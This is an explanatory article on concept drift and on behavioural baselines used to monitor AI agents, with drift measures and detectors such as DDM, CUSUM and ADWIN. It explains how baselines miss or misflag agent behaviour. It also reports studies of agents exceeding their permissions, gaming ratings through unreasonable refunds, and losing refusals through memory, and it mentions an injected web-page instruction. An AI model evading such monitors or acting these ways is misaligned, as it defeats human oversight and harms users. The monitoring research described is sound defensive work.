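# Concept drift in deployed AI systems and the fading of old behaviour from monitoring baselines

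## What are concept drift and a behavioural baseline?

Concept drift is a change over time in the data a deployed machine-learning system receives, or in the relation between its inputs and the correct outputs. It can affect any system that learned from past records, including monitors. A monitor is a program that watches another system and raises an alarm when that system's behaviour looks unusual. It does this by comparing new behaviour with a baseline, which is a stored description of normal behaviour in the past. As users, tasks and software change, the baseline becomes less accurate, and the monitor begins to flag ordinary work or miss behaviour that should raise an alarm.

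Computer security has long used this method. The *Guide to Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems (IDPS)* (US National Institute of Standards and Technology, 2007) gives the example of a network where web traffic averages 13% of bandwidth during working hours. Monitoring software records this average and alerts an administrator when web traffic's share rises well above it. Operators can apply the same method to AI agents, which are programs in which a language model carries out a task by choosing actions, often calls to tools that read files or run searches. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Cyber Security Centre and partner agencies, advises operators to look for unusual patterns while an agent runs, using either fixed rules or behavioural baselines.

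### Two ways for the data to change

If X is what a system receives and Y is the correct answer, the joint distribution P(X, Y) gives the probability of every combination of the two. *Characterizing Concept Drift* (Webb, Hyde and colleagues, 2015) uses the now usual definition of a "concept" as this joint distribution. Drift has occurred between times t and u if P_t(X, Y) ≠ P_u(X, Y).

The joint distribution splits into two factors, P(X, Y) = P(X) × P(Y|X), where P(Y|X) is the probability of each answer given the input. Either or both can change. In an example slightly extended from Webb and colleagues, a factory makes products a and b in equal numbers, and one in ten of each has a defect. Engineers then improve product a, and its defect rate falls to 5%. This changes P(Y|X), the chance of a defect given the product, but not P(X), the mix of products. An inspector who still expects 10% from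 both is now wrong about a, which is half the output. Later, customers come to prefer a, until it makes up 80% of production. The overall defect rate drops from 7.5% to 6%, but only P(X) has changed, so an inspector who expects 5% from a and 10% from b is still right.

Only a change in P(Y|X) can make a correct rule wrong. A rule assigns an answer to each input, so if the right answer for each input stays the same, the rule stays correct however often each input turns up. According to *Learning under Concept Drift* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2020), a change in P(X) alone does not move the decision boundary, the line that separates inputs with one answer from inputs with another.

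A model's performance can fall even when P(Y|X) stays the same, because real models are rarely correct everywhere. Suppose a model errs on 2% of common cases and 30% of rare ones. When rare cases make up 5% of the traffic, its overall error is 3.4%. If they grow to 40%, the error rises to 13.2%, although no correct answer has changed. *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation* (Bayram, Ahmed and Kassler, 2022) likewise names thin coverage of the input space in the training data as one reason why models fail after deployment. *Concept drift*, a reference page from the engineers' association IEEE, is therefore too strong in describing the change in P(Y|X) as the case that actually harms performance.

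A change in P(X) is usually called virtual drift or covariate shift, and a change in P(Y|X) is usually called real drift. Usage is inconsistent. In the survey by Bayram and colleagues, "concept shift" refers both to a change in these probabilities and to any sudden change.

Many records have no Y. For example, a log of an agent's tool calls lists what the agent did, but not whether each call was proper. For such data, Webb and colleagues define the concept as the distribution of the recorded events, and drift as a change in that distribution.

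### How drift unfolds

Researchers also classify drift by how it unfolds over time. Sudden drift replaces one pattern with another all at once, as when technicians recalibrate a sensor and every later reading is slightly higher. In gradual drift, the old and new patterns alternate, with the new one becoming more frequent. This happens when engineers replace a faulty node in a sensor network and switch between the two nodes while they test the new one. Incremental drift passes through intermediate states. For example, a machine part's vibration slowly increases as the part wears. Recurring drift brings back an earlier pattern, as when someone uses a phone app one way at home and another way at work.

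Gradual and incremental drift are easy to confuse. Webb and colleagues write the alternating kind, in which each event belongs wholly to the old pattern or wholly to the new, as a mixture, P_t = (1 − f_t) × P_old + f_t × P_new, where f_t rises from 0 to 1. As f_t rises, the daily totals change smoothly, just as they would if every event were changing a little. A monitor that works from daily totals therefore cannot separate the two cases, though one that looks at individual sessions sometimes can.

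A single odd event is an outlier and does not count as drift. Short episodes are harder to classify. On Cyber Monday, the sales day after the US Thanksgiving weekend, an online shop's figures differ from those of almost any other day, then return to normal. Researchers have disagreed about whether a learning system should adjust to such a brief change or ignore it.

### What a baseline contains

In early intrusion-detection systems, the baseline was called a profile. The research institute SRI, in documentation for its NIDES system, defined a profile as a description of a subject's normal (expected) behaviour. The subject could be a user, a group, a remote machine or the whole system. For an AI agent, a simple baseline is the action distribution, which is the proportion of its actions that are of each kind, such as calls to a particular tool. Parts of the baseline may describe legacy behaviour,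 a pattern that was once common and is now rare or absent. A typical example is calls to a tool that newer software has replaced.

A normality shift is a change in legitimate behaviour, rather than in attacks or faults. *Anomaly Detection in the Open World* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2023) gives software patches, new devices and new network protocols as causes. *When Normality Shifts* (Huang, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) uses the term more loosely for any valid behaviour missing from the training data, which includes cases where nothing has changed. NIST's *Guide to Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems (IDPS)* describes such a case, in which a monthly maintenance job that moves large files sets off an alert because it didn't run while the baseline was being recorded. An analyst can't tell from an alert alone whether behaviour has changed or the baseline was incomplete. An incomplete baseline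 needs a longer record, but a true shift may need a shorter one, because the older data no longer reflect normal behaviour.

### False alarms and misses

A monitor raises a false alarm (a false positive) when it flags legitimate behaviour, and has a miss (a false negative) when it passes harmful or faulty behaviour. Monitors commonly reduce behaviour to a score and raise an alarm when the score crosses a threshold, so lowering the threshold gives fewer misses but more false alarms. According to NIST's guide, many organisations accept this trade-off, although it takes more of their analysts' time. The false-alarm rate is the share of normal cases that raise an alarm. At a rate of 1%, a monitor checking 1,000 actions a day raises about ten false alarms daily, even before any drift.

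Many security monitors are trained only on normal behaviour. Han and colleagues point out that changes in attackers' methods don't make this training out of date, because it included no attacks, but that changes in normal behaviour harm these monitors more than other detectors. A classifier trained on both normal traffic and known attacks may still place a new kind of legitimate traffic closer to the normal traffic than to the attacks. A monitor with only a baseline of past normal behaviour measures distance from that baseline, and new legitimate behaviour increases the distance just as an attack does.

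Online retail is an everyday example, since new products keep appearing. *Correcting False Alarms from Unseen* (2025) tested a detector on five real datasets of linked records after adding normal categories absent from training. The detector confused the new categories with anomalies. It also became less reliable on the familiar categories, because detectors of this type blend each record with those linked to it, some of which were now unfamiliar.

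*AnoShift* (2022) arranged ten years of network traffic chronologically and found that anomaly detectors consistently did worse the further the test data was in time from the training data. Probable reasons include users joining and leaving the network, changing interests and software updates. Updates also opened new routes for intruders, so attacks changed along with normal traffic, and not all of the decline was due to changes in normal traffic.

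A change in P(X) can make a monitor's rule wrong when its baseline consists of action shares, because the rule treats actions that used to be rare as suspicious and is therefore itself a statement about P(X). If an agent starts to write files more often, and every write is as legitimate as before, P(Y|X) is unchanged but the alarms still go off. Han and colleagues rely on the earlier point that a change in P(X) leaves a correct rule correct when they set such changes aside as harmless to performance, but that point does not hold for this kind of baseline.

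Missed detections can rise at the same time, because the old baseline still accepts whatever was once common, including behaviour that nobody has a good reason to produce any more. An intruder who used a retired tool at its old rate would match the baseline.

### An agent with four tools

An agent might make 1,000 tool calls a day. At first, 60% of them read files, 25% run searches, 10% write files and 5% use an old export tool. Some months later, 50% read files, 25% run searches, 25% write files and none use the export tool.

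| Tool | Calls per day, before | Calls per day, after | Change in share (absolute) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read | 600 | 500 | 0.10 |
| Search | 250 | 250 | 0.00 |
| Write | 100 | 250 | 0.15 |
| Old export tool | 50 | 0 | 0.05 |

A common measure of the gap between two such distributions is the total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences:

d(P, Q) = ½ × Σ |P(a) − Q(a)|, summed over all actions a.

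Here the distance is ½ × (0.10 + 0.00 + 0.15 + 0.05) = 0.15. The sum is halved because it counts each call that moves from one tool to another twice. The distance ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no action in common. A value of 0.15 means 150 of the 1,000 calls would have to move to a different tool to turn the first mix into the second.

Webb, Lee and colleagues (2017) chose this distance in *Understanding Concept Drift* because it is symmetric (the distance from May to June equals the distance from June to May) and takes little computation. It also handles zeros. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, another widely used measure, becomes infinite when we compare the old mix with the new, just because the export tool has dropped out.

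Two days drawn from the same distribution would still differ by chance. With 1,000 independent calls a day at the original shares, the expected distance between them is about 0.026. Real calls cluster, because one task often produces a run of reads, so the true noise is larger. Even so, a distance of 0.15 that persisted for days would be hard to attribute to chance.

A single number does not show where the change lies. The complete disappearance of the export tool adds only 0.025 to the distance, about as much as chance alone would produce in total. The change is clear when the tool is measured separately, because if its true share were still 5%, the chance of a day without a single call would be below one in 10²². Webb and colleagues recommend measuring variables separately for this reason. In Australian electricity records, the overall distance jumped on 2 May 1997, when a trial market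 between states opened. Measuring the variables separately showed that most of the jump came from three of the five, which had been constant until that day.

They also warn that the distance can only stay the same or rise as a record gains dimensions. If the operator of the four-tool agent logs the folder, the user and the hour along with the tool, small differences add up and the distance approaches 1, until it no longer distinguishes ordinary weeks from alarming ones.

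The amount of drift measured also depends on which periods are compared. In a set of airline records, Webb and colleagues found large changes from Friday to Saturday and from Saturday to Sunday, but little difference between the first and second weeks as wholes. An agent that serves an office may well behave differently at weekends too.

Even if the operator is confident that the change in the four-tool agent is real, the log can't show whether it warrants an alarm. The company may have retired the export tool, told the agent to write its files directly, and moved it from answering questions to drafting documents. Or the export tool may have broken in the same week that an instruction hidden in a web page led the agent to copy data into a shared folder. Both explanations produce the same figures, 500, 250, 250 and 0. *Adaptive Anomaly Detection in the Presence of Concept Drift* (2025) calls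 this difficulty drift-anomaly ambiguity. Han and colleagues conclude that a person has to label at least some of the new cases, because a monitor with only normal data cannot tell the two apart. In the notation above, the log gives P(X), but whether the calls are legitimate concerns Y, and the evidence for that is elsewhere, in a change request or in the contents of the files.

The empty row in the table creates another problem if a single export call arrives half a year later. The call is routine compared with the original baseline of fifty a day, but if old records have lost weight at a rate set by a half-life, it may look like something the agent has never done. It could be for a yearly report due that month, or it could be someone trying a tool that the company forgot to switch off.

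## Why does an AI agent's mix of actions change over time?

An agent's action distribution depends on the work it receives and on how it does each kind of work. Let w_k be the share of the agent's calls that come from tasks of kind k, and P(a|k) the share of action a within those tasks. Then

P(a) = Σ w_k × P(a|k), summed over all kinds of task k.

An office agent might use 70% reads and 30% searches to answer questions, and 40% reads, 20% searches and 40% writes to draft documents. If 80% of its calls come from answering questions, writes make up 8% of all calls. If drafting grows to half of the calls, writes rise to 20%, and the total variation distance between the old and new mixes is 0.12, even though the agent handles both tasks as before. New tasks and users change the share of calls from each task, w_k. A new model, a new tool or a growing memory mostly changes the mix of actions within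 each task, P(a|k). An operator who logs only tool names sees the overall mix and can't tell which of the two changed.

### New tasks and new users

The AI company Anthropic has analysed about 400,000 sessions that about 235,000 people had with its coding agent, Claude Code, between October 2025 and April 2026. The number of users doubled between January and mid-February 2026, according to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026).

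That study measured the length of turns, which run from when Claude Code starts work until it finishes or asks a question, or the user interrupts it. The longest turns (the 99.9th percentile) grew from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January, then shortened somewhat from mid-January. Anthropic suggests that the new users brought a wider range of work, and that people returning from holidays replaced hobby projects with more tightly defined tasks. Anthropic could not measure either effect separately.

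The median turn stayed between 40 and 55 seconds over the same months. Anthropic considers this natural in a fast-growing product, because new users give the agent less freedom, and their shorter turns offset the longer turns of experienced users. If that is right, a baseline built from all users can look steady while experienced users' sessions change substantially.

Further shifts are likely as agents spread to other kinds of work. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of a sample of 998,481 tool calls made through Anthropic's API, and no other field accounted for more than a few percent. If a company opens its coding agent to the sales department, customer records and emails will appear in a log that used to hold file edits and test runs.

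### More autonomy with experience

At the time of these measurements, Claude Code asked the user to approve each action unless the user changed the settings. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let every action run automatically in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. Anthropic's explanation is that as users gain experience, they move from checking each action beforehand to letting the agent run and stepping in when something goes wrong.

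Automatic approval can change an agent's mix of actions in two ways. The agent runs actions that a cautious user would have refused, and it goes on to steps that the user would otherwise have done by hand. In about 7% of interruptions, users wanted to take the next step themselves, such as testing or deploying the code. Anthropic measured approvals, interruptions and turn lengths, but not how each user's mix of tools changed with experience, so the size of the effect is unknown.

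The comparison between new and experienced users has another weakness. It covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by the following February was an unusually heavy user. These users may have been more willing to loosen the controls from the start.

Later figures show the same trend. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That share was growing by roughly 5 percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks off.

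### A new model under an old name

A provider can replace a model with a newer version while keeping the name that operators use to call it. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, gives this as one reason why a model that passed its safety tests may behave differently a month later. *It's the Thought that Counts* (2025) reports that the Gemini models on Google's cloud platform changed twice while the researchers were designing their persuasion test. On some extreme topics, the last of the three versions tried to persuade people about 50 percentage points less often than the earlier ones.

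The best-known comparison, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), tested the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models then behind ChatGPT, on the same questions. GPT-4 correctly judged whether numbers were prime 84% of the time in March and 51% in June. The share of its programs that ran as delivered and passed their tests fell from 52% to 10%.

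Part of this apparent decline came from a change in format. The June version put formatting marks around its code, and Chen and colleagues counted any program with such extra text as a failure. When they removed the extra text, the June version scored 70%, compared with 52% for the March version. This check appears in a revised version of their paper. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor had criticized the first version, in the essay *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, for never testing whether the code was correct.

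Narayanan and Kapoor also objected that all the numbers in the paper's first version were prime. When they tried 500 composite numbers, the March model nearly always answered "prime" and the June model nearly always answered "composite", so each did well on only one kind of number. The revised paper uses 500 primes and 500 composites, and the March model still scores 84%. The choice of composites probably explains the disagreement. Narayanan and Kapoor left out numbers with a factor below 30, while Chen and colleagues drew from all composites in their range. Many of those are even or end in 5, and the March model could identify them as composite. The June model usually skipped the working and answered "composite" almost every time, which gives about 50% on a balanced set.

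A monitor compares behaviour, so a change of format can affect its results even when ability stays the same. Chen and colleagues also ran a simple agent, built with the LangChain software, that searched Wikipedia to answer questions requiring several facts. Its rate of exactly correct answers rose from 1.2% with the March version of GPT-4 to 37.8% with a later version, partly because the software had been unable to read some of the March version's replies, which did not follow the expected format. An agent whose replies cannot be read may repeat calls or stop early, so its mix of actions would change once the replies became readable.

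Some variation occurs without any update. When GPT-3.5 answered a set of opinion questions twice, the two runs disagreed on 2.8% of answers for the March version and 7.0% for the June version. Answers from the two versions disagreed with each other 27% of the time.

*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) compared test results from August and October 2025 for ChatGPT-5, accessed under the same name both times. The tests scored conversations for negative behaviour, such as flattery, and positive behaviour, such as pushing back. In August, the model showed about ten times as much negative behaviour as positive, but by October the ratio had roughly reversed. The August results came from the benchmark's original tests, so the procedure could have differed, but an older model, ChatGPT-4o, scored about the same both times, which makes this explanation unlikely.

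Kaplan, who built a test for such changes, points out that neither comparison includes the smallest change it could have detected. Both also cover answers rather than tool calls, except for the Wikipedia agent.

### New tools

An agent can do only what its tools allow. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, counted about 4,900 public tools in January 2025 and 177,000 in February 2026. The tools belonged to 19,388 MCP servers, small programs that offer tools to agents through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol. Stein collected the servers from the code-sharing site GitHub and the registry Smithery, then used a language model to sort their tools into three groups. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something, such as by editing a file or sending an email. Fourteen people checked 100 tools each and agreed with the model's sorting 81%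 of the time.

Action tools rose from 27% to 65% of monthly downloads between November 2024 and February 2026. They made up 36% of the tools themselves. Nobody counted how often agents called the tools. Stein had download figures for 3,854 of the servers and treated each installation of a server as one use of every tool on it. Installing a server with two reading tools and eight action tools therefore counts as two uses of reading tools and eight of action tools, even if the agent only ever reads.

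The download figures leave out private copies and tools that run on someone else's server. Stein warns that the figures may mostly reflect what developers try out rather than what companies run every day. The early shares also rest on little data, since there were only about 80,000 downloads in January 2025, compared with 14 million in February 2026.

The direction of the trend is still probably right. Among servers from registered companies, the share of action tools rose even more, from 21% to 71%. Much of the growth came from tools that operate a web browser or a whole computer.

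General tools such as browsers make a baseline of tool names less informative, because one name covers many kinds of action. A click may open a page or send a payment. If an agent switches from ten specialised tools to a browser for the same work, its action distribution changes almost completely, although its effects do not. Its effects could later change while the log still shows only clicks.

### Prompts, settings and permissions

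A single line in a prompt can change an agent's behaviour more than a new model does. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) hid malicious code in popular software projects and asked agents to turn the projects into tools. An agent running Qwen3-235B refused 7% of the time. After the researchers told it to assess each project's safety and refuse unsafe ones, it refused 69% of the time.

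An agent's behaviour can also change when operators change its settings. They often shorten a model's step-by-step reasoning, or switch it off, to save time and money. Kaplan trained a small reasoning model on medical advice of which up to three-quarters was harmful. With reasoning on, the model behaved indistinguishably from one trained only on correct advice, but with reasoning off, its behaviour got steadily worse as the harmful share grew.

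Permissions can change for many users at once. On 14 August 2026, Anthropic began making "auto mode" the default for new Claude Code sessions on three of its subscription plans. In this mode, a classifier checks each action in place of the user and blocks those it considers irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. After a block, the agent usually looks for a safer route or asks the user. A baseline recorded in July could therefore lack the longer uninterrupted runs and the second attempts that follow a block. For some users, the new default was stricter than their old settings because auto mode ignores any rule broad enough to let arbitrary code run.

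### Memory and self-training

An agent that stores notes on past tasks and reads them before new ones can change its behaviour while its model, prompt and tools stay the same. Shao and colleagues had a coding agent work through a set of software problems for three rounds and distil strategies from its attempts. Before this, the agent refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code. With the strategies in its context, it refused 54.4%, and the rate of successful attacks rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. Telling the agent to treat its memories as references and decide independently raised refusals to only 66.9%.

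Memory can also change behaviour suddenly. In another experiment, Shao and colleagues simulated 100 rounds of customer service and gave the agent ten test queries after every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it became much less safe. They found in the logs that the agent had recently granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating for it. From then on, it treated refunds as a way to earn high ratings. Ten queries per check measure behaviour only coarsely, but the logs provide evidence linking the change to the highly rated refund.

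The refund experiment used a single model. In a broader test, Shao and colleagues wrote 40 short histories in which a questionable shortcut had earned good feedback, and gave them to seven models as memories. On average, the models took the harmful shortcut in about 72% of cases, while none took it without the memories. The result shows that memory can easily mislead a model, but because the researchers wrote the histories for the test, it doesn't measure how often this happens in deployed systems.

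Agents that learn from their own experience can change more than their notes. When language models trained on tasks they had generated themselves, their safety declined gradually over 200 training steps, which is incremental drift. Shao and colleagues also let an optimiser rearrange an agent's steps to improve its coding scores. Refusals of harmful requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, although the new arrangement looked harmless. The agent made three attempts and combined them into one answer, but in doing so it could favour a more detailed attempt even when that attempt was also more harmful.

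### The agent's effects on its surroundings

In the refund experiment, the agent's action led to a rating, the rating entered its memory, and the memory changed its later actions. The same loop can occur with anything an agent changes and later reads, such as files, support tickets or code.

Tools can also form such a loop. Shao and colleagues gave agents 25 pairs of tasks, in which the first task might lead the agent to write a tool and the second gave it a risky opportunity to reuse that tool. Across eight models, the agents handled the second task unsafely about 65% of the time. In a separate example, an agent wrote a tool to remove names, phone numbers and similar details from customer data, then used it on medical records. The tool left in ages and postal codes, which could identify the patients. For a monitor, each of these tools is a kind of action that did not exist when the baseline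 was recorded.

Agents also build tools for one another. Stein found signs of AI assistance in 6% of new MCP servers in January 2025 and 62% in February 2026. The true shares are probably higher, because the search relied on labels that coding agents leave in a project's files and history. This evidence is indirect because it concerns who wrote the tools, not how the tools affected any agent's behaviour. Neither Stein nor Shao and colleagues followed a deployed agent long enough to see its own effects change its mix of actions, so the evidence from real use is weaker for feedback than for the other causes.

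### Drift within one long task

All of these causes can make an agent's mix of actions differ from one week to the next. The mix also changes within a single task, because an agent tends to gather information first and act on it later. This change starts again with each task unless the agent carries something over in memory.

When an agent's mix of actions changes over the course of a task, a change in task length can cause drift across weeks. Suppose reads make up 80% of an agent's first 20 calls on any task and 40% of its calls after that. Reads then make up 80% of a 20-call task and 48% of a 100-call task. If users start to assign longer tasks, the overall share of reads falls, even though the agent behaves the same at every stage of a task.

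In *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) studied a more worrying change, in which an agent goes beyond its permissions because extra access looks useful, without any attacker being involved. In one example, an agent drafting a follow-up email already has the contact record it needs, but also looks through private customer history and searches a manager's mailbox. They write the limits of a task as B = (D, T, S, H), where D is the data the agent may use, T the tools, S the scope of the task and H the period over which it may keep acting. A run shows authorization drift if at least one action falls outside B.

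The benchmark by Cao and colleagues has 648 tasks in seven fields, including finance, security and office work. Each task is designed to be achievable within the limits, but the results of permitted calls contain details that make a forbidden call look like the natural next step. Cao and colleagues screened the tasks by having two models attempt each one four times. A task passed if at least one run made all the required calls and at least two of the eight runs overstepped. The benchmark is therefore a stress test, and its results do not estimate how often agents overstep in ordinary use.

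Across 13 models and 25,207 runs, the most capable models overstepped in 43% to 61% of their runs. Llama 4 Maverick overstepped in 3%, but it completed only 27% of the tasks. Overstepping was usually avoidable, since 86% of the tasks had at least one run that succeeded within the limits. The three models with the highest rates overstepped in about 85% of attempts at tasks where they had overstepped at least once.

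There are two reasons to be cautious about the benchmark. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, one of the two models used to screen the tasks, later had the highest rate of all, and the screening may have favoured tasks that elicit the measured behaviour from it. A human reviewer also checked 20 of the tasks and found the permitted route feasible in only 70% of them.

Agents overstepped in different ways as a run went on. They mostly collected too much data between 20% and 50% of the way through. Between 60% and 80%, they tended to widen the task or continue past its intended end, and their use of forbidden tools peaked after 70%. Some of this pattern comes from the design, because each temptation appears only after a particular permitted call.

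The results also suggest how much a change of model or software could alter an agent's behaviour from one week to the next. On the same tasks, rates ranged from 3% to 61% depending on the model. Cao and colleagues then ran Qwen3.6-35B-A3B inside software that makes a plan and then carries it out. Its rate fell from 61% to 8%, but among the runs that stayed within the limits, the success rate dropped from 94% to 23%, so much of the apparent gain in safety came with a failure to complete the tasks.

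For longer histories, *Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) reports that detectable drift began after a median of 73 interactions in 847 simulated workflows. Rath modelled teams of agents in office automation, finance and compliance, and used the first 20 interactions of each workflow as its baseline. He combined twelve measures, such as tool choice and agreement between agents, into a stability index from 0 to 1, and counted drift as detectable once the index fell below 0.85.

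The median of 73 thus depends on the model's assumption about how quickly the simulated agents change. It also depends on the index, which uses windows of 50 interactions and so could hardly have shown drift much earlier. The paper's limitations section mentions data from financial services and observation periods of up to 18 months, but the workflows were simulated, according to the methods section. Rath suggests that agents drift because old material crowds their context and because small errors build up as their outputs become their later inputs. Both explanations are plausible, but a simulation without real agents cannot confirm them.

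### Which causes leave a dated record

When an agent's mix of actions shifts, an analyst can look for an event that happened at about the same time. Each cause leaves some dated traces, but important parts of a cause may leave none.

| Cause | Possible dated record | What the record can miss |
|---|---|---|
| New tasks and users | New accounts, access grants | Existing users who bring different work |
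| More autonomy | Edits to permission settings | A growing habit of approving without reading |
| New model | Release notes, dated model versions | An update behind an unchanged name |
| New prompts, tools or permissions | The operator's change history, suppliers' announcements | Changes that outside suppliers make without notice |
| Memory | The time of each stored note | Which note changed the behaviour |
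| Effects on surroundings | File and code histories | How separate changes combined |

An operator's agent may change on a different date from the one announced. Auto mode became the default for some Claude Code users from 14 August 2026, but users who had set a different default kept it, and customers on the Enterprise plan were due to follow later. The operator therefore needs a record of which mode each session ran in.

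If the provider offers dated versions of a model, an operator can request one instead of using the model's general name. The model then changes only when the operator switches versions, so the date of the change is known. This works only until the provider withdraws the version. *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* notes that in 2023 OpenAI kept its dated versions available for only a few months and required developers to switch to another.

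Changes caused by memory are harder to trace, even with complete logs. Shao and colleagues could connect the refund problem to one event because they had tested the agent every ten rounds and knew roughly when its behaviour changed. Without such tests, an operator may have thousands of dated notes and no way to tell which one changed the agent's behaviour.

Gradual changes in how people use an agent may not correspond to any particular event. The longest Claude Code turns nearly doubled in length over about three months, and the increase was smooth, with no jump at model releases. Anthropic suggests that growing trust, more ambitious tasks and steady product improvements all contributed.

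## How is drift detected when correct answers become available?

An operator who can't trace a change to a dated event can still tell whether it does harm, as long as the correct answers become known later. For example, a bank eventually learns which borrowers repaid. Each correct answer is a label, and comparing labels with the model's predictions gives an error stream, with a 1 for each wrong prediction and a 0 for each right one. If the error rate rises and stays high, the model is performing worse than before.

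Error-based detectors look for this lasting rise. According to Bayram and colleagues, the main advantage of these detectors is that they react only when performance suffers, whereas detectors that compare inputs can raise alarms over harmless changes. However, an error-based alarm does not show whether P(Y|X) changed or only P(X). In *What Changed?*, Oda (2026) ran several error-based detectors on artificial data in which only P(X) changed, and they still raised alarms. Retraining after such an alarm took 2,000 labels and improved accuracy by 0.2 percentage points.

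### DDM

Gama, Medas and colleagues (2004), in *Learning with Drift Detection*, based their Drift Detection Method, DDM, on the expectation that a learning model's error rate falls as long as the data stay stable. After n labelled cases, p is the share of errors so far. If the errors are independent, p has a standard deviation of

s = √(p(1 − p)/n).

DDM updates p and s after every case and records their values as p_min and s_min whenever p + s reaches a new low. It gives a warning when p + s reaches p_min + 2 × s_min and declares drift at p_min + 3 × s_min. The system then trains a new model using only the cases since the warning. If the error rate drops before reaching the drift level, DDM treats the warning as a false alarm and keeps the old model.

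Suppose a model has been wrong on 10% of 1,000 cases, so p_min is 0.1 and s_min is about 0.0095. The warning level is then 0.119 and the drift level 0.128. If the error rate jumps to 30% and errors arrive at exactly that rate, the warning comes after 49 more cases and the alarm after about 104. By then p has risen only to 0.119, because the 1,000 earlier cases still count in full. DDM therefore takes longer to raise an alarm when a model has worked well for longer. With 10,000 earlier cases, the same jump would take about 308 cases to detect.

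Gama and colleagues tested DDM with three kinds of model. On an artificial dataset whose rule changed abruptly twice, DDM cut a neural network's final error rate from 35% to 0.2%. The simplest model, a perceptron, gained little and did slightly worse on some datasets. On the Australian electricity records, DDM selected the 3,836 most recent records for training, and a decision tree trained on them mispredicted 10.4% of the last day's price movements. A tree trained on all the earlier data mispredicted 18.7%, and a search through 134 training periods found none better than DDM's choice.

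Gama and colleagues did not know when the electricity data drifted, so this result shows that dropping old records helped, but not that the alarms were correct. Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues (2026) object to this kind of test in *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods*, because accuracy after retraining depends on both the detector and how well the model adapts.

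### CUSUM and Page-Hinkley

CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum", avoids averaging new errors with a long history. E. S. Page published it in 1954 for industrial inspection. It starts from zero and adds up the errors in excess of the normal rate:

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + e_t − p₀ − τ).

Here e_t is 1 if case t is an error and 0 if not, p₀ is the normal error rate, and τ is a tolerance for small rises. The alarm goes off when S_t reaches a threshold h. At the normal error rate, the sum tends to shrink by τ per case. Because it can't fall below zero, a long period with few errors does not offset later errors.

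The Page-Hinkley test uses the same idea. In its usual form, it replaces p₀ with the average error rate so far and raises an alarm when the running total rises h above its lowest point.

After the error rate jumps by Δ, each case adds Δ − τ to the sum on average, where τ is the tolerance. In *The Blind Spot Paradox*, Minato, Popineau and colleagues (2026) therefore estimate the expected delay as about h/(Δ − τ) cases, where h is the threshold. With a threshold of 50 and a tolerance of 0.005, a jump of 0.2 would take about 256 cases to detect, and a jump of 0.05 about 1,111. The formula assumes a fixed normal rate. If the test instead uses the average error rate so far, starting with 1,000 earlier cases, the new errors raise that average, and the delay for a jump of 0.2 grows from 256 cases to about 294.

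Raising the threshold lengthens the detection delay proportionally but the time between false alarms exponentially. With a normal error rate of 10% and the same tolerance, a standard approximation for CUSUM gives one false alarm in roughly 20,000 cases at a threshold of 25, and one in roughly 400,000 at a threshold of 50. The delay after the error rate jumps by 0.2 only doubles, from 128 cases to 256. Minato and colleagues found that these detectors can miss a drift entirely if the model keeps learning and recovers before the sum reaches the threshold.

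### ADWIN

CUSUM needs a normal error rate, and many other detectors need a fixed window length. ADWIN, short for "adaptive windowing", needs neither. Albert Bifet and Ricard Gavaldà introduced it in *Learning from Time-Changing Data with Adaptive Windowing* (2007). It keeps a window of recent results that grows while the error rate is stable. As new cases arrive, ADWIN tries different ways of splitting the window into an older part with n₀ cases and a newer part with n₁. If the two error rates differ by at least ε for any split, it drops the oldest cases and checks again. The basic bound is

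ε = √(ln(4n/δ) / 2m), where n = n₀ + n₁ and m = 1/(1/n₀ + 1/n₁).

The operator chooses a small probability, δ. Bifet and Gavaldà proved two guarantees that hold when the results are independent. If the true error rate has been constant throughout the window, the chance that ADWIN shortens the window at any given step is at most δ. If the true error rates of the window's two parts differ by more than 2ε, ADWIN shortens the window to the newer part, or less, with probability at least 1 − δ.

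The first guarantee applies to each step separately, so ADWIN has many chances to cut the window by mistake over a stream of 100,000 cases. However, the bound is conservative, and the true rate of mistakes is usually well below δ.

With δ at 0.002, if the error rate jumps from 10% to 30% after 1,000 cases, ADWIN cuts its window after about 225 more. Common software uses a tighter bound that accounts for variance, so it reacts somewhat sooner. ADWIN is relatively slow to detect small changes. If the older part of the window is long, halving the jump roughly quadruples ADWIN's delay but only about doubles CUSUM's.

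### Detection delay and false alarms

The three methods cannot be ranked by their delays of 104, 256 and 225 cases, because their settings allow different numbers of false alarms. A fair comparison has to measure both delay and false alarms. Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026) measured both in *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?*, using an artificial stream with gradual drift and the errors of several models, including naive Bayes (a simple probability model) and a Hoeffding tree (a decision tree that grows as data arrive).

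| Model | Detector | Cases between false alarms | Mean delay (cases) | Drifts missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | ADWIN | 9,728 | 518 | 40% |
| Naive Bayes | CUSUM | 91,195 | 2,858 | 60% |
| Naive Bayes | DDM | 238,456 | 2,689 | 70% |
| Hoeffding tree | ADWIN | 6,846 | 603 | 20% |
| Hoeffding tree | CUSUM | 70,801 | 975 | 40% |
| Hoeffding tree | DDM | 1,408 | 711 | 40% |

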